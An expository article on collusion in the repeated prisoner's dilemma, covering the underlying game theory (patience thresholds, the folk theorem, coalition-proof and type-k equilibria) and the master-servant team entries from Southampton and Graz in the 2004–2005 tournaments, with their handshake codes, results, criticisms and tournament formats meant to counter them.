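# Groups that cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else in repeated cooperation games

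## Reciprocity, and what a colluding group needs to last

A colluding group is a set of players who cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, including outsiders who would have cooperated with them. The idea comes from the theory of repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to one another's earlier moves. Much of that theory concerns reciprocity, or returning good for good and bad for bad, which lets self-interested players sustain cooperation without an authority to enforce it. Members of a colluding group reciprocate cooperation only with one another. Examples include teams of programs in computer tournaments, price cartels, feuding ethnic groups, rings of accounts in online reputation systems and, more recently, AI agents.

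### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, neither seeing the other's choice first. Four letters stand for a player's possible payoffs, and the numbers are those that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in the 1980s:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
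| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The order T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does. But if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Most theorists also require 2R to exceed T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

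In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into defection. John Nash objected that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Nash briefly described the strategy now known as grim trigger and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. In theory, if both players know which round is last, they will defect in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually assume that after each round another follows with probability δ. δ can also measure how much a player values the next round's payoff compared with this one's, which is why a high δ is called patience.

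A strategy is a complete rule for playing the repeated game. Always-defect is the simplest hostile strategy. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat players are reciprocators, meaning they cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

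How patient must two players be? Suppose one of them faces grim trigger. Cooperating for ever earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting earns T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ), cooperation is at least as good when

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, that is, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so the players need at least an even chance of meeting again. Under tit-for-tat the chance must be higher, because a player can defect once, accept one round of punishment and return to cooperation. Doing so earns more than steady cooperation unless δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here.

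Patience allows players to sustain cooperation, but also many other outcomes. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, covers all of them. According to Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak's *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, any feasible average payoff can arise in equilibrium provided each player gets at least P. The possible outcomes include permanent cooperation, permanent defection and lopsided bargains in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only half the time, as long as the first player still gets more than P. In games with more players or moves, the minimax payoff replaces P. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium players will reach, and it gives no reason to expect a fair one.

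Evolutionary models somewhat narrow the range of strategies that can last. In these models, strategies that score above the population's average become more common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a few players using another strategy cannot displace it. If V(i, j) is the score of strategy i against strategy j, John Maynard Smith's condition for i is that, for every rival j, either V(i, i) > V(j, i), or the two are equal and V(i, j) > V(j, j). No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, because a newcomer can always copy the established strategy in every situation that comes up and so score the same. The usual example is unconditional cooperators among tit-for-tat players. The two behave identically when nobody defects, so the unconditional cooperators may multiply by chance, and players who always defect can then exploit them.

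Bendor and Swistak weakened the last inequality to "at least as great", which requires only that newcomers fail to take over. Many strategies meet this condition, at any level of cooperation from none to complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises another of their results as a limit of one half, meaning that no population can resist every invading group as large as itself. Strategies that never defect first and always retaliate come close to that limit when δ is near 1, so reciprocity is about as robust as a strategy can be, though a large enough bloc can still overturn it.

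All this is direct reciprocity, in which players respond to what a partner did to them. Under indirect reciprocity, a player treats others according to how they have treated third parties. That requires gossip, records or scores, which a colluding group can also corrupt.

### Which groups count as colluding

Many groups favour their own members without colluding in this sense. A merchant may lend to cousins on easy terms and forgive their lapses, but still deal honestly with any stranger who deals honestly in return. Members of a colluding group defect against outsiders even when those outsiders cooperate.

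A shunned minority is harder to distinguish from a colluding group. Suppose the majority refuses to cooperate with a small community, whose members respond as any reciprocator would. The record of play shows cooperation inside the community and defection across its boundary, just as it would for a colluding group. The two groups differ in how members would treat an outsider who cooperated with them. If no outsider ever does, the record is not enough to distinguish them, and an accusation of collusion may blame the community for defection that the majority started.

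For any group that does qualify, three questions decide how long it can last.

- **Internal stability:** does any member gain by cheating the group?
- **Advantage:** do members do better than outsiders?
- **Recognition:** can a mimic, a player who passes for a member and gives nothing back, get in?

Group members face the same temptation as everyone else, since defecting against a cooperating fellow member earns 5 instead of 3. If the group permanently treats a cheat as an outsider, the patience condition above still applies, and δ ≥ 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation within the group. If members cooperate with one another unconditionally, a cheat gains an extra 2 every round, and something outside the game, such as a common owner, has to stop members from cheating.

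Members can recognise each other by a handshake, which is a fixed sequence of opening moves, or by a tag, which is a visible mark with no connection to behaviour. A programmer may design the handshake, or it may evolve unplanned. Outsiders can copy either signal. If members check only at the start, a mimic who defects from then on gets 5 points a round while they get 0. Members who keep watching and retaliate limit the loss to about one round, so the retaliation used against cheats also works against mimics.

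### Earning more, and earning more than others

Whether a colluding group gains an advantage by defecting against outsiders depends on whether its members' payoffs are compared with what they would have earned by cooperating or with what the outsiders earn. Suppose δ = 0.9, so that a match lasts ten rounds on average, and a member of the group meets an outsider who plays tit-for-tat. The member defects throughout, earning 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. Weighted by δ, this comes to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 a round, and the outsider gets 0.9. If they had cooperated, both would have earned 3. The member therefore earns 1.6 less a round than it would have by cooperating, but still earns 0.5 more than this outsider, whose payoff falls by 2.1.

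This conflict doesn't arise with outsiders who cooperate unconditionally, because the member scores 5 every time. Defecting against reciprocators can only help a member if rank matters, or if members meet each other often enough to make up the loss. A group therefore has a break-even share, which is the share of the population it needs before its members score more than outsiders.

Hilbe and colleagues classify strategies by this distinction. A player with a partner strategy gets R when paired with its own kind and never lets an opponent earn more than R. If the opponent earns R, the partner does too. A player with a rival strategy never earns less than its opponent. When a game has a finite expected length, no strategy can be both, because partners are never the first to defect and rivals are never the first to cooperate. Grim trigger is a partner strategy if δ is high enough, and always-defect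 is a rival strategy at any δ. Members of a colluding group can avoid this incompatibility by acting as partners to each other and as rivals to everyone else. To do this they must be able to tell members from outsiders, which is one more reason recognition matters.

In Axelrod's first tournament, tit-for-tat had the highest average score without beating a single opponent head to head. Average score and head-to-head results also differed in two studies that Hilbe and colleagues review, in which people played against a computer program without being told what it was. An extortionate program, designed to take the larger part of any gain, outscored every human it met. A generous program earned more on average, because people would not cooperate fully with the extortionate one.

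Small populations favoured rivals in simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, who varied population size from 2 to 64 players and tested ten million new strategies one after another in each run. When only a few players compete, harming an opponent noticeably improves a player's own standing. In a large population, the same harm benefits everyone else about equally, but only the player who inflicts it gives up payoff to do so.

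### When players can change their strategies together

The usual test, Nash equilibrium, requires that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is too weak for groups, whose members can act together. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed strong equilibrium, which requires that no set of players can all gain by changing strategies together.

Few games have a strong equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use the one-shot prisoner's dilemma to show why. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together, and mutual cooperation is not one because either player would gain by defecting alone. The game has no strong equilibrium, even though the players would not have kept an agreement to switch from mutual defection to cooperation. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria*,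 therefore looked for agreements that players can keep without binding commitments. In a coalition-proof equilibrium, no set of players has a joint change that benefits all of them and is itself safe from further deviation by some of them. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof.

Moreno and Wooders also give an example of two players colluding against a third. Each of three players shows heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two; otherwise player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. If everyone flips a coin independently, all three match a quarter of the time, so players 1 and 2 lose half a penny a game on average and player 3 gains a penny. If players 1 and 2 instead share one coin, whose result player 3 cannot see, they always match each other and match player 3 half the time. This coordination alone brings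 everyone's average to zero, whatever player 3 does.

### Two prisoners and the police

Li and Kendall (2015) extended the idea to repeated games with what they call a type-*k* equilibrium. A group of *k* players settles on a joint plan, and each member uses a trigger strategy, following the plan as long as the other members do and otherwise switching permanently to minimax play. This is a type-*k* equilibrium if the members cannot do better by all changing their plan together. Unlike a strong equilibrium, it need not be an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and the players need not communicate.

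Their first example adds a police player, Z, to a dilemma between two prisoners, X and Y. The police choose between L and R, and receive whatever the prisoners lose. Payoffs appear in the order X, Y, Z:

| Prisoners' moves | Police play L | Police play R |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | −3, −3, 6 | −2, −2, 4 |
| X defects, Y cooperates | 1, −5, 4 | 2, −4, 2 |
| X cooperates, Y defects | −5, 1, 4 | −4, 2, 2 |
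| Both cooperate | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −2 |

L is better for the police whatever the prisoners do, and each prisoner does better by defecting. If the game is played once, the prisoners therefore get −3 each and the police get 6. If it is repeated indefinitely, the prisoners can both cooperate, using a trigger strategy to deter cheating. They then get 0 each, and the police payoff falls from 6 to 0. The police cannot retaliate effectively, since switching to R would lower their own payoff by 2 a round and raise each prisoner's by 1. Zero is the police's minimax payoff, the lowest the prisoners can hold them to.

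Li and Kendall present this as an equilibrium that the folk theorem misses, because the theorem in its strict form covers only payoffs above every player's minimum. But the strict form does not rule out equilibria at the minimum, and the version quoted earlier, with its "at least P", already includes them, so the discovery seems smaller than it sounds. The example is more useful for showing that two players, using only ordinary trigger strategies, can push a third down to its minimum payoff and keep it there.

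In their second example, X and Y can cooperate in a way that also benefits Z, but they gain more by taking turns at Z's expense. All three players choose L or R, and L is always better for the individual. If everyone plays L, each gets 2. Suppose Z keeps playing L. When X and Y both play R, they get 3 each and Z gets 4, so everyone gains. When only one of them plays R, that player gets 1, the other gets 9, and Z loses 1. If X and Y take turns playing R, they average 5 each. Z then loses 1 in every round, which is again the worst that the pair can inflict. Turn-taking beats steady cooperation because 9 + 1 exceeds 2 × 3, which the usual definition of the prisoner's dilemma rules out.

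A player is tempted to cheat in the rounds when it is due only 1. Switching to L would bring 2, a one-time gain of 1, but the trigger would then return everyone to 2 a round for ever. Li and Kendall compare that gain with the average loss of 5 − 2 = 3 in each later round, so the arrangement holds if 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … > 1. The sum is 3δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ > 1/4. Averaging makes this condition stricter than necessary. A player who accepts 1 is due 9 in the next round, and cheating would reduce that to 2, so with exact alternation any δ above 1/7 is enough. Under either threshold, the pair needs much less patience to exploit Z than two players need to cooperate in the standard dilemma. Li and Kendall acknowledge that the arrangement is fragile in another way, because one member's departure from the plan leads all the others to depart from it too.

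### Splitting a coalition

Trigger strategies have a further weakness when the punishment hurts everyone equally, because everyone then has the same reason to call it off. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) examines which arrangements survive when any set of players can agree to deviate together at any point, including during a punishment. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma does not survive, however patient the players are, because once punishment has begun, both players are stuck with mutual defection and would gain by agreeing to skip it.

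Punishing one person works better. Ali and Liu illustrate this with three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, who decide each month which two will share a room. Ann and Bella share now. Bella gets 2 from living with Ann, would get 3 with Carol, and gets 1 alone. Carol would also like to move in with Bella. If Bella and Carol pair off, Ann and Carol share from the following month and Bella is left out. Bella then expects (1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 from moving, which is no more than 2 once δ reaches 1/2, so she refuses. Carol doesn't need to be punished, because one member's refusal is enough to stop a joint move. In general, patient players can break up any coalition by making one member the scapegoat in this way, unless its members' interests coincide completely.

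Only secret payments inside the coalition change which outcomes repetition can support. In another of Ali and Liu's examples, a firm buys goods worth $10 a period from two suppliers, either of which could fill the whole order at no cost. In a single period, the firm can play them off against each other and keep everything. With δ = 2/3, repetition can support a split of $4 for the firm and $3 for each supplier, provided that everyone sees who pays whom and can choose the scapegoat accordingly. If the firm can pay in secret, it can offer one supplier the entire $10 for a single period to cut the other out. If play then returns to the one-period outcome for good, the favoured supplier averages 10/3, a little above 3, and the firm averages 20/3, well above 4, so both gain. No other punishment can save the split, because nobody outside the deal can see which of the two to blame.

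Theorists have not agreed on how to treat such groups in general. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) covers only players who deviate one at a time. It leaves open how to define equilibrium when a coalition can deviate, and whether its members would share their information.

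## The Southampton team that won the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament

Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's original computer tournaments, in which each researcher could enter only one program. Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao reran the competition in 2004 and 2005, twenty years after Axelrod's book about the originals. They invited researchers to enter several programs each and added leagues with noise, in which a small share of moves were switched to the opposite of what the program had chosen. The rest of the format was Axelrod's. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself in matches of about 200 rounds, and the programs were not given the exact length in advance. The program with the highest total score won.

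Programs from the University of Southampton took the top three places among the 223 in the 2004 league without noise. According to Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the winner scored 117,057 points and the next two scored 110,611 and 110,511. Grim trigger, a standard program entered by the organisers, came fourth with 100,611, so the winner was 16% ahead of the best outsider. Slany and Kienreich, who had entered rival programs from Graz, think grim trigger ranked so high because so many of Southampton's programs defected against everyone else. Against such opponents, grim trigger stops cooperating for good after a single defection, while a more forgiving program keeps losing points by trying to restore cooperation.

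Southampton almost certainly entered 112 programs, just over half the field. In the team's own paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) report four teams of 28, and Slany and Kienreich also counted 112 in the results. Grossman (2004) put the number at 60 in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, an article for *Wired*, and later research, including *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), has repeated that figure. The team told Grossman that about 20 programs would have been enough.

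### From the opening code to exploitation

The rules allowed no communication outside the game, so the programs had to identify one another by their moves. Each team had one leader ("master" in the sources), and its other members were servants ("slaves") that played to make the leader win. Every program began a match with a handshake, a fixed sequence of moves that it played regardless of what its opponent did. The leader had one sequence and the servants shared another. After the handshake, each program compared its opponent's opening moves with both sequences to decide how to play the rest of the match.

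| Pairing | Play after the opening code |
|---|---|
| Servant and leader | The servant cooperates and the leader defects |
| Two servants | Both cooperate, whatever happens |
| Leader and its own copy | Both cooperate |
| Servant and outsider | The servant defects throughout |
| Leader and outsider | The leader cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |

Only the servants were hostile to outsiders. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, though it could have used any other good strategy, and it got its advantage from the servants. In a 200-round match without noise, the leader scores almost 1,000 points against a servant, while an outsider scores little more than 200. Each servant therefore opens a gap of nearly 800 points between the leader and a rival. Steady cooperation would bring each of them 600 points, so half of the gap is the leader's gain and half is the rival's loss.

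A program that copied the servants' code, or produced it by chance, could not exploit them for long. Each servant kept checking the other program's moves after recognizing the code, and if a supposed fellow servant defected more often than noise could explain, the servant defected for the rest of the match. This check could not detect a false leader, because the real leader also defected against servants, so the team gave the leader a separate code. A rival might meet dozens of servants, but they would reveal only their own code, and it would meet the leader just once. If the team reused the codes the following year, anyone with a record of the earlier moves could copy the leader's.

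The scheme had a precedent in the early 1990s, when Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu ran a tournament in which players could leave a match at any time and collect 2 points for each remaining round. Rogers and colleagues describe servants in that tournament that defected for fifty rounds and then always cooperated. Most opponents left during the defections. The leader was programmed to stay, and it then defected against a partner that would never retaliate. The servants did not check who they were playing, so any player that stayed long enough could have exploited them. Southampton improved on this by making cooperation conditional on a code.

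### How long the code should be

A longer code uses up rounds in which the servants could be feeding the leader, but a very short one lets outsiders match it by accident. Suppose the code has L moves. There are 2^L possible sequences, and the team uses two of them, so if it chooses its codes at random, the probability of telling an outsider from a team member is

P(discrimination) = 1 − 2/2^L.

Rogers and colleagues found that, without noise, the leader did best with a code of about seven moves, for which this probability is 0.984. Its score fell steeply with shorter codes and gradually with longer ones. The best length did not depend on the size of the team or the number of rivals.

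Noise adds the danger that two members will fail to recognise each other. If each move has a probability γ of coming out wrong, both players must get through L moves without a slip:

P(recognition) = (1 − γ)^(2L).

At the 10% noise level the team assumed, two members using a seven-move code would recognise each other only 23% of the time. The best code length falls to three moves. Discrimination is then 1 − 2/8 = 0.750 and recognition is 0.9^6 = 0.531, so members mistake a quarter of outsiders for fellow members and fail to recognise each other almost half the time.

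This is the same problem as sending a message over a bad telephone line, which engineers solve with error-correcting codes. The sender adds redundant symbols that let the receiver recover the original message even if a few symbols arrive wrong. Southampton's programs used moves as the symbols. Each program encoded a short word as a longer opening sequence, and decoded the other player's opening before comparing it with the team's words. The team considered three codes. Two were built from the standard Hamming code, and the third was a Bose–Chaudhuri–Hocquenghem (BCH) code, written [15,5] because it turns a five-symbol word into fifteen moves.

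| Code | Word length | Opening moves | Slips corrected | Discrimination | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.531 |
| Hamming, one block | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.723 |
| Hamming, two blocks | 8 | 14 | 1 in each block | 0.992 | 0.527 |
| BCH [15,5] | 5 | 15 | 3 | 0.937 | 0.892 |

Under the BCH code, a player's fifteen-move opening remains readable as long as no more than three moves go wrong. At 10% noise, the probability of this is 0.944 for each player, which when squared gives the 0.892 for both players. The improvement in recognition more than made up for the longer opening. With five players on the team, the leader scored 22% more than an ordinary tit-for-tat player in the same tournament, compared with 14% more under the plain three-move code.

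For the competition, the team also had to choose specific code words. An outsider whose usual opening moves are close to a code word can pass as a member after only one or two errors. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006) explain in *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* that a good code word therefore differs as much as possible from the rivals' likely openings. The team did not know who the rivals would be, so it tested every word against a population of 18 known strategies.

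### Results against 18 rivals

The team's main experiments used the same 18 strategies as opponents, including always-defect, unconditional cooperation, several versions of tit-for-tat and a few programs that only repeated a pattern. Two of them, Gradual and Adaptive, usually beat tit-for-tat. Rogers and colleagues added two to five team players, always one leader and the rest servants, and used the BCH code. Scores are points per round at 10% noise.

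| Players on the team | Leader's score | Team's average | Best rival's score | Tournaments won, 10% noise | Tournaments won, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.282 | 2.347 | 48% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.306 | 2.298 | 86% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.330 | 2.256 | 92% | 83% |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.349 | 2.218 | 96% | 90% |

The paper's text also gives win rates of 3.4% and 70.2%, but these are left over from the 2006 version, where they were for a team of three. A team of three made up only a seventh of the field but won 86% of the noisy tournaments. Gradual was always the best rival, and its score fell with each servant added.

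Teams did better with noise than without it because noise damages reciprocity more than it interferes with the handshake. When two tit-for-tat players meet at 10% noise, one accidental defection starts a chain of retaliation, and their scores soon approach those of random play, (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round. Two servants that recognise each other ignore accidental defections, so both moves come out as cooperation 81% of the time, and each servant averages 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89 a round.

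With noise, a servant also loses very little by defecting against every outsider, because the cooperation it refuses would probably have broken down anyway. In the test population without any team, always-defect scored 2.175 against tit-for-tat's 2.647 when there was no noise. When there was noise, always-defect scored 2.278, slightly more than tit-for-tat's 2.245.

### The 2005 tournament

For the 2005 competition the organisers limited each entrant to 20 programs. By then others had copied the idea. *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) reports 36 entrants in the noisy league, of whom 29 sent one program and four sent the full 20. Southampton, the Graz team and Jiawei Li were three of those four, and each entered a leader with 19 servants. Including the organisers' own programs, the league had 165, and the noise level was 10%.

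Southampton's leader won the noisy league with an average of 433.8 points a match, and Li's leader came second with 414.1. Au's program DBSz came third with 408.0, the best result for a program without servants. In the league without noise, leaders from different teams took three of the top four places, and the Graz team's leader came first.

Au and Nau (2006) analyzed the moves in the noisy league in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, and their counts suggest that Southampton's error-correcting code helped its players recognize each other despite the noise. Southampton's leader defected while its servant cooperated in 64% of their rounds together. Even with perfect recognition, noise would limit that figure to 81%. The figure was 47% for Li's team and 10% for the Graz team, whose handshake had no protection against noise. Graz's leader and servants defected against each other in 77% of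 their rounds.

The three teams also made the average match less cooperative. In matches between the 105 programs that belonged to none of the teams, both players cooperated in 31% of rounds and both defected in another 31%. Across all 165 programs, mutual cooperation fell to 13% and mutual defection rose to 55%, because most of the 60 team programs defected against nearly everyone they met.

DBSz came close to the leaders by using an improved form of reciprocity. It builds a simple model of how the other player responds to each combination of moves. When a move contradicts the model, DBSz plays as before for a few rounds, and treats the move as a change of policy rather than an accident only if the odd behaviour continues. Against programs outside the three teams, DBSz achieved mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat, which finished 33rd.

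### Why would anyone be a servant?

The press reported that Southampton had beaten tit-for-tat, and critics objected within days. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), pointed out that a servant has no reason to take part. A mutant that uses the code to recognise leaders, defects against them, and plays tit-for-tat with everyone else should do better than a servant. Once such mutants have replaced the servants, the leaders lose the points they got from them.

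The theory of repeated games supports Shalizi. In an equilibrium every player gets at least P, or 1 a round, but a servant paired with its leader gets 0. The leader also can't punish a servant for rebelling, as a member of an ordinary group could punish a cheat, because the leader already defects in every round. The servants keep cooperating because the same people wrote all the programs and cared only about the best score among them.

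Other critics objected to the scoring. *Tit for Tat*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argued that the team had exploited a winner-take-all rule. Based on press reports, it estimated that Southampton's players scored less on average than tit-for-tat, so a team that wanted the highest total should have entered many copies of tit-for-tat. Servants that always defect against outsiders lower the outsiders' scores without raising their own side's. In the comments on Bertram's *Iterated PD* (2004), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, one reader replied that life has winner-take-all contests too, and gave soldiers and religious martyrs as examples of servants. Patri Friedman answered that soldiers cost a great deal to raise, while an extra tournament entry cost nothing.

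Friedman's point seems stronger. People do sacrifice themselves for a side, but a side that must feed and train its servants has to win enough to support them. The tournament did not test whether a side could do that.

One comment under the Princeton post asked for a team whose members would average more than if they had all played tit-for-tat. In the 2007 experiments, the team of five averaged 2.349 at 10% noise. Tit-for-tat scored 2.103 in the same tournament and 2.245 when there was no team in the field. Rogers and colleagues did not run five tit-for-tat players for comparison, but these figures suggest that their team did better than five such players would have.

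In the real tournament of 2005, Southampton's leader and servants together averaged 379.9 points a match, less than the 388.2 scored by tit-for-tat, despite tit-for-tat's poor rank. The team of 20 made up only 12% of the field, while a team of five had made up 22% of the test population, so the servants had proportionally fewer teammates to cooperate with. They also faced more opponents that could keep up cooperation despite noise. DBSz, for example, got about 2.65 points a round from its cooperative opponents, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players caught in retaliation.

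The Southampton scheme may not last when successful strategies multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear. Nick Jennings, who led the Southampton team, told Grossman that early tests on a grid pointed to an evolutionarily stable strategy. But Li, the runner-up of 2005, later concluded with colleagues that the original scheme would fail, because the servants soon die out and leave the leaders with nobody to exploit (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018, *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). They therefore designed a version that replaces its servants. Every member starts as a leader, and in each generation a leader has a 70% chance of permanently becoming a servant.

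Their players occupy a grid of 200 by 200 squares. Each plays its eight neighbours, and the highest scorer in a neighbourhood then takes over the square in the middle. Take a leader on the edge of a block of members, with five members and three tit-for-tat players around it. In a long match it gets about 5 a round from a servant, 3 from another leader and 1 from a tit-for-tat player. If s of the five members are servants, its total is

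5s + 3(5 − s) + 3 × 1 = 18 + 2s.

The block spreads if this exceeds the 24 points that a tit-for-tat player gets when all its neighbours also play tit-for-tat, so s must be greater than 3. In matches of 50 rounds, the points lost during the opening code raise the requirement to 3.55, which in practice means four servants. Li and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of the group must be servants for it to hold its border. In their simulations, the group started with 20% of the squares, shrank sharply while its members were scattered, and then spread from the few clusters that had formed until it eliminated tit-for-tat.

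This shows that servants can survive evolution, but only under rules that favour them. Each square goes to the best scorer nearby, so the grid repeats a winner-take-all contest thousands of times. New servants are also descendants of the leaders, a case that Shalizi had already treated separately. If servants and leaders are relatives, like sterile worker ants and their queen, a servant's sacrifice helps spread its own genes. Shalizi argued that once the payoffs include that benefit, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

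### Changing the tournament to stop teams

If servants do badly, a tournament could defeat teams by eliminating its weakest players as it goes along. A computer science project group at Dortmund developed formats based on this principle in *Neue Ansätze für das Gefangenendilemma* (Baranski, Ehlers and colleagues, 2006). Rogers and colleagues tested their own team in three of these formats, all of which repeat the round-robin many times.

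- **Ecological:** high scorers enter the next tournament in several copies and low scorers drop out, until copies of one program fill the field.
- **Remove worst overall:** after each tournament, the program with the lowest total over all tournaments so far leaves, until one remains.
- **Remove worst:** the program with the lowest score in the latest tournament leaves, whatever it scored before.

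Without noise, the Dortmund group found all three moderately effective. Ordinary reciprocators keep cooperating with one another and score well, while servants get no points from their leader and few from the players they defect against. The servants fall to the bottom of the ranking and drop out, and the leader is left with only the points it can earn by playing tit-for-tat.

With noise the results were quite different. These are the shares of tournaments that a team player won at the 10% noise level:

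| Format | Team of 2 | Team of 3 | Team of 4 | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round-robin | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Ecological | 61% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Remove worst overall | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove worst | 46% | 49% | 51% | 55% |

When the format repeatedly eliminated the worst program overall, a team of at least three players was unbeatable. In the noisy test population, the servants did not rank last, and in teams of four or five they ranked directly below their leader because they gained more from one another than they gave away. The format therefore eliminated outsiders, and the team became a larger share of the field with each elimination.

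Removing the latest loser did hurt the team, cutting a five-player team's win rate from 96% to 55%. Rogers and colleagues attributed the drop to luck, since one noisy tournament decides who leaves and the results become more erratic as the field shrinks. When they repeated each tournament to average out luck, the team did better under all three schemes than in the ordinary format. Even without the repeats, the next most successful program, a more forgiving tit-for-tat, won only 20% of the time against a team of five.

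These tests used the 18 strategies the team had practised on, few of which cope well with noise. The 2005 field was harder. If the leader scored 433.8 and all 20 Southampton programs averaged 379.9, the servants averaged about 377, which is below tit-for-tat's score. Against that field, a rule that removes low scorers might well have worked better than it did in the team's experiments.

Organisers can also limit the number of servants directly. Au recalculated the 2005 scores without some of them, removing the same number from each of the three teams. Each step raised DBSz's average by 3.9 points and the Southampton leader's by only 0.33. DBSz overtook Li's leader after three servants were removed from each team, and Southampton's after nine. Au and Nau conclude that their program would have won if teams had been limited to ten. That conclusion slightly favours their program, because the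 calculation keeps all 20 of Au's own programs, many of which cooperated with DBSz, while a limit of ten would have removed half of them. However, those programs did not collude. They cooperated with outsiders too, and most other entrants scored less when Au removed them.

The strictest limit on entries is one program per entrant. In 2005 the organisers ran a separate league under that rule, with 50 programs, and Li won it with APavlov, which had no servant programs to help it. But a limit on entries works only if the organisers know who sent each program. Kendall told Grossman that preventing collusion between entrants would be impossible, and the Graz team had already entered some of its programs under an invented name.

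## The Graz entries: how large a group must be before war on outsiders pays

The team from Graz also entered a leader with servants. Wolfgang Slany had submitted a first version to a competition in 1988, long before Southampton's entry. For 2004 and 2005, Slany and Kienreich named the scheme CosaNostra, the leader the Godfather and the servants Hitmen. With outsiders, the Godfather plays OmegaTitForTat, the team's variant of tit-for-tat, which cooperates out of turn to end alternating retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem to move at random. In their chapter on the competitions, Slany and Kienreich also work out how large a group must be before it gains from hostility to outsiders, and argue that organisers cannot reliably detect such a group.

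### How a Hitman recognises the Godfather

Slany and Kienreich worried that a stranger might "take over" a Hitman by producing the Godfather's opening moves by chance. The Hitman would then cooperate while the stranger defected. Like a Southampton servant facing a false leader, it would have no way to detect the mistake. One remedy is to repeat the handshake during the match and have the Hitman treat any opponent that cooperates at other times as a stranger. But if the handshake came every ten rounds, a program that cooperated at random a tenth of the time might cooperate in the right rounds for a while. The Godfather therefore varies the interval and signals the next one during each handshake.

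A handshake takes three rounds. In the first, the Godfather cooperates and the Hitman defects. In the other two the Hitman cooperates, and the Godfather's moves encode the number of rounds until the next handshake is over:

| Godfather's two moves | Rounds until the next handshake is over | Rounds of exploitation before it |
|---|---|---|
| Defect, defect | 26 | 23 |
| Cooperate, defect | 19 | 16 |
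| Defect, cooperate | 15 | 12 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 8 | 5 |

If an opponent departs from this pattern, the Hitman defects for the rest of the match and the Godfather switches to OmegaTitForTat. A tit-for-tat player passes the first handshake but fails in the fourth round, when it returns the Hitman's cooperation.

The Godfather loses points each time it repeats the handshake. It gets 0 instead of 5 in the first round, and loses another 2 for each of its two signalling moves that is a cooperation. Because it chooses those moves at random, it loses an average of 7 points every 17 rounds. It therefore gets about 4.6 points a round from each Hitman, or about 920 in a 200-round match, compared with the almost 1,000 that Southampton's leader got from a servant.

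The changing intervals protect a Hitman only from opponents that match them by chance, so the protocol, like Southampton's codes, works only while it stays secret. A mimic programmed with the table could exploit every Hitman in the field, and by always announcing the longest interval it would earn 4.8 points a round, more than the Godfather.

The arrangement also breaks down under noise. When each move has a 10% chance of coming out wrong, one of the two partners slips about once every five rounds, and almost any slip ends the arrangement for good. This explains why the Graz leader got so little from its servants in the noisy league of 2005, where it did not make the top 25 in Au's ranking.

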